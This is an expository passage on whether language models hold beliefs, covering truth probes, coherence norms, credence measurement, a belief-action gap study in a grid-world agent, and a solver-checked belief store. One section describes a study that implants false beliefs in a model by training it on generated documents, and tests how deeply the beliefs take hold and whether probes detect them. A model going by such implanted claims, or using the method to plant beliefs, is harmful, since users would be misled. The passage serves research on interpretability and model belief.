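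When a probe classifies a false statement as true, either the model has a false belief or the probe has misread the model. With the temperature sensor, one could look at how the program used the stored value. Nobody can yet read a language model's program in this way, so researchers need other tests.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can satisfy each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

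| Condition | What it requires | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers | True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well |
| Coherence | The readings are roughly consistent, cover sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and do not change when someone rephrases a statement | Otherwise it is unclear what the model believes |
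| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for different subjects | Researchers can then apply it where they do not know the answers |
| Use | The model uses the representation in the way appropriate to belief when it determines its output | Beliefs guide action |

Accuracy is a version of Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, which would allow for a model that had learned from misleading text. They decided against this because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less about the model's success. The accuracy condition applies only to well-settled questions. On these, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners, so accuracy alone cannot identify belief.

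Coherence brings a norm of rationality into the description, since Herrmann and Levinstein want a probe's readings to be close to logically consistent or to obey the laws of probability. This is partly a requirement of good measurement. A thermometer that gave different readings in English and French would be faulty, and so is a probe that gives different results for the equivalent statements "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But requiring consistency can hide inconsistency in the model itself. If researchers choose the probe with fewer contradictions, they can't cite its readings as evidence that the model is consistent. Principle D of KD45 caused the same problem in a stricter form. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the probe on one set of statements and counting contradictions on another.

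Coherence also isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs. "True in the world of Sherlock Holmes" is as coherent a property as "true", provided the stories are consistent and settle every question.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity pragmatic. It is neither a norm for the model nor part of what people ordinarily mean by belief. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not find them systematically. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Earlier work found different truth directions even for closely related kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found consistent directions in capable models but not in weaker ones. Its probes, trained on simple statements, also worked on logical combinations and short question-answering tasks.

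Use is the most clearly descriptive condition, because it concerns what causes the model's output. Researchers can test it by changing the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. This inference assumes that the model is trying to give good advice, since a model trying to get someone wet would use the same belief differently. The description therefore still depends on a weak assumption of rationality.

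### Do norms of coherence apply?

If a probe showed that a model had contradictory beliefs, the model would be at fault only if norms of rationality applied to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, distinguish irrational things, which fail to meet norms that apply to them, from arational things, such as toasters, to which the norms do not apply.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational, even if it represents the world:

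1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there need be nothing wrong with imagining something false.
2. The internal states of such a model are correct insofar as they help it predict its training text.
3. A false representation that predicted the text better would therefore be doing what it should.
4. So these states are not beliefs, and norms for belief do not apply to them.

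The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that captured it faithfully should be expected to contradict itself too.

Most people use models that have had further training. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire the aim of being true, and so can be beliefs to which norms of coherence apply. They acknowledge the objection that raters reward what they believe to be true.

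On their view, whether a model has beliefs depends on its history. They hold that training on text selected for its truth can give internal states the function of being true, but that training on text that merely happens to be true does not. Two developers could therefore use the same text for different reasons and end up with identical networks, only one of which would have beliefs, though no probe could tell them apart. Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, look at what a representation does in the network, so they would have to treat the two alike.

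Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's degree of belief without assuming that it is coherent. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities it gives to every form of assent, as(p), and every form of dissent, ds(p). Its credence in p is then:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 54% to assenting to p, 6% to dissenting and 40% to evasive replies. Its credence in p is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. If its credence in ¬p, measured the same way, is 0.25, the two credences sum to 1.15, but the laws of probability require them to sum to 1. The definition therefore allows for credences that violate this norm, as a descriptive account should.

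To show that this is a fault in a model that aims at truth, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. One measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between the credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Lowering both credences by 0.075 makes them add up to 1, and the result is more accurate whether p is true or false:

| Credences in p and ¬p | Inaccuracy if p is true | Inaccuracy if p is false |
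|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.25 | 0.0725 | 1.3725 |
| 0.825 and 0.175 | 0.0613 | 1.3613 |

The definition works only for beliefs that the model reveals in its answers. We cannot use it to detect a lie, which would require access to the model's beliefs independently of those answers. Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that norms for revising beliefs apply to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what would count as a model's evidence. Engineers who edit a model to remove a false belief change it from outside, whereas the wine agent gives up its belief about Australia in response to a contradiction that it found itself.

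### Sceptics and interpretationists

Some sceptics deny that language models can have beliefs even in principle. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because fundamentally all it does is "sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans keep track of the truth about some things because it helps them do that. Keeping track of the truth could likewise help a model predict text. This reply shows only that a model might have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no representation meets their conditions. It also does not answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a true representation may help with prediction but deny that it is a belief.

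Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman summarise interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The view resembles Dennett's intentional stance and does not require any particular internal representation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the idea into an experiment without committing to it as a theory of belief.

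They gave various models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked 16 separate questions about one unknown, such as whether the patient has the disease. One question asked for a probability, two asked for a judgement on a five-point scale, and thirteen asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision a, the assumption was:

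logit Pr(a = yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are constants fitted for each question. A stronger belief must make "yes" more likely. This is a mild norm of rationality, which does not require the belief to be true or reasonable.

If the belief is real enough to be useful, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of a model's answers and predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers to two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions for the best models remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants in two fields and tested them in the third. Weaker models were much less predictable.

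Smolin and Wilder posed some of the decisions in three equivalent versions. One was a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. This bet is worth taking when zr > 1 − z, that is, when z > 1/(r + 1), so for r = 2 the threshold is one third. The other two versions stated the threshold directly, or told the model that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest model switched from "no" to "yes" at roughly the same belief in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to take the bet.

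Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic can accept these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. The experiment also covers only one unknown at a time. It does not test whether a model that believes p and "if p then q" also believes q, so it does not address the problem of the logic student.

Smolin and Wilder also asked what the beliefs belong to. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences in the reasoning. Saying that a model believes p can therefore be misleading without the context. Similarly, one ascribes a belief to a programmed agent such as PRS in a particular state, not to its code. The network's fixed weights are like the code, and the text it has processed so far is like part of the memory.

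### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can separate belief from truth by training a model to believe something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 claims, usually training Llama 3.3 70B on one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible events after the model's training cutoff to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One claim was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450 °F, when it is 350 °F.

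They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 candidates. The second directly edited selected weights in the network. The third trained the model further on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web texts and 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presupposed the claim.

They tested indirectly whether the model did more than repeat the claim. They asked the model that had learned about cakes to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompted models and models trained on documents mostly applied the false claims in these tasks, except when the claims were absurd, but directly edited models did not.

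The tests show that the model could draw the consequence when it needed it, but not that it had worked out anything about oven maintenance before it was asked. This ability is closer to Duc's "after some course of thought" than to a stored belief.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models' beliefs in two ways. They told a model that it had been trained on a falsehood and should answer from first principles, or they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept the belief, but prompted models often gave it up. Making one document-trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect.

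Standard truth probes did not reveal this difference. After either method, they classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false for most claims. So after prompting, a probe can indicate a belief that the model abandons when challenged. The model may have briefly believed the claim, or the probe may have measured what was true according to the prompt.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any single direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 facts that it had learned normally, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. For the document-trained model, the probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection did not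 prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because one of the probes relied partly on signs of how normal a text was, and the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A yes-or-no belief operator can't describe this well unless it also refers to the context. Slocum and colleagues instead speak of belief depth, which comes in degrees.

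### Acting on a belief

A model could hold a belief firmly and still fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At every step it received a complete map as text, reasoned, and moved one square. They recorded 200 attempts, totaling 3,194 decisions.

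Probes estimated the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. A second procedure used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both given the estimated beliefs.

For example, suppose a probe gives a 90% probability to square A and 10% to square B:

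| Move | Value if in A | Value if in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 2.3. If it moved up, there would be no gap, even if it were in B, because the measure compares the action with the model's belief, not with its actual location.

Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, meaning that the model acted more consistently with the estimated beliefs. But the estimates became vaguer and less accurate, which suggests that the gap did not shrink because the model had worked out its position more precisely. The probes' best guess was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

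These numbers depend on estimates of the model's values, which predicted its moves poorly. In new cases, they predicted the move 29.2% of the time before the model reasoned, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and 45.2% of the time after it reasoned. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect poor estimates of the model's values.

Questioning the model gives more direct evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning to find out which move it favoured. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases it answered all six questions about the current situation correctly throughout.

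They also tried to control the model's choice. When they gave it reasoning copied from a different decision, it usually favoured the move that went with that reasoning. But pushing its activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. This shows that being able to read something from a network is different from being able to use it to control the network. It does not show that the model ignored its beliefs, because the researchers had not edited the activations that represented its position or the key.

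So far, researchers can only measure how often a language model's actions fit its beliefs, whereas Dennis and colleagues could prove a link from belief to intention for the robot that lifts rubble.

### A belief store beside the model

A designer can have a model write down its beliefs in a form that a logic program can check, instead of reading them from its activations. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) built such a system in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents, each run by a language model, deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. An agent's reply can include a private section of beliefs about the game, a message to the other agents, and an action.

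The system checks the belief section before the agent acts:

1. It translates the text into answer set programming, a language of facts and rules.
2. A solver called Clingo looks for a set of sentences that satisfies all the facts and rules together. If there is none, the beliefs are inconsistent.
3. The system searches for a smallest group of statements that causes the conflict, and a language model explains the conflict in ordinary English.
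4. The agent rewrites its beliefs and tries again, up to three times.

Suppose an agent writes that it is in district 1 and that district 4 is next door. If the program includes the map, which shows that the two districts are not connected, the solver will find the conflict. If the agent writes that district 4 has 40 units of medicine when it has 5, its beliefs may still be consistent, in which case the solver will not detect the error.

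The result also depends on the translation into logic. The agent in the museum example believed that the museum was open if it was a weekday, open if it was not a weekday, and not open. Answer set programming has one "not" for sentences the program cannot derive and another for sentences that are definitely false. If the translation of "it is not a weekday" uses the first, the solver finds a contradiction. If it uses the second and the program contains nothing about what day it is, neither rule applies and the beliefs pass the check. The agent's English doesn't determine which translation is right, and Kostka and Chudziak report that vague wording limited the check's usefulness.

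Results in the game were mixed. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without the extra sections. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when it wrote down both its own beliefs and its expectations of the other agents. Llama 3.1 8B did best with expectations alone and got worse when it also had to write a belief section. All the models are now old. Since every agent with a belief section also had the solver, the experiment cannot show whether the logic helped or whether writing the beliefs down was enough.

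The solver shows that the translated text is consistent with the rules the designer supplied. It does not show that the model believes the text or that the action follows from it, because the check does not connect the belief section to the agent's next move. Okcu and colleagues found that changes to written reasoning had a strong effect, which suggests that the text will often influence the move. But the model that correctly reported a wall and then walked into it would have passed a consistency check on its report.

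A designer could make the connection stricter by giving the final decision to an ordinary program that reads the store. The program could block any move between two districts unless the store contained the belief that they are connected. The designer could then prove, as for any BDI agent, that the agent never moves between districts without that belief, whatever the language model writes. The belief in the theorem would be an entry in the store, so one would still need a probe to test whether the network represents the districts as connected.
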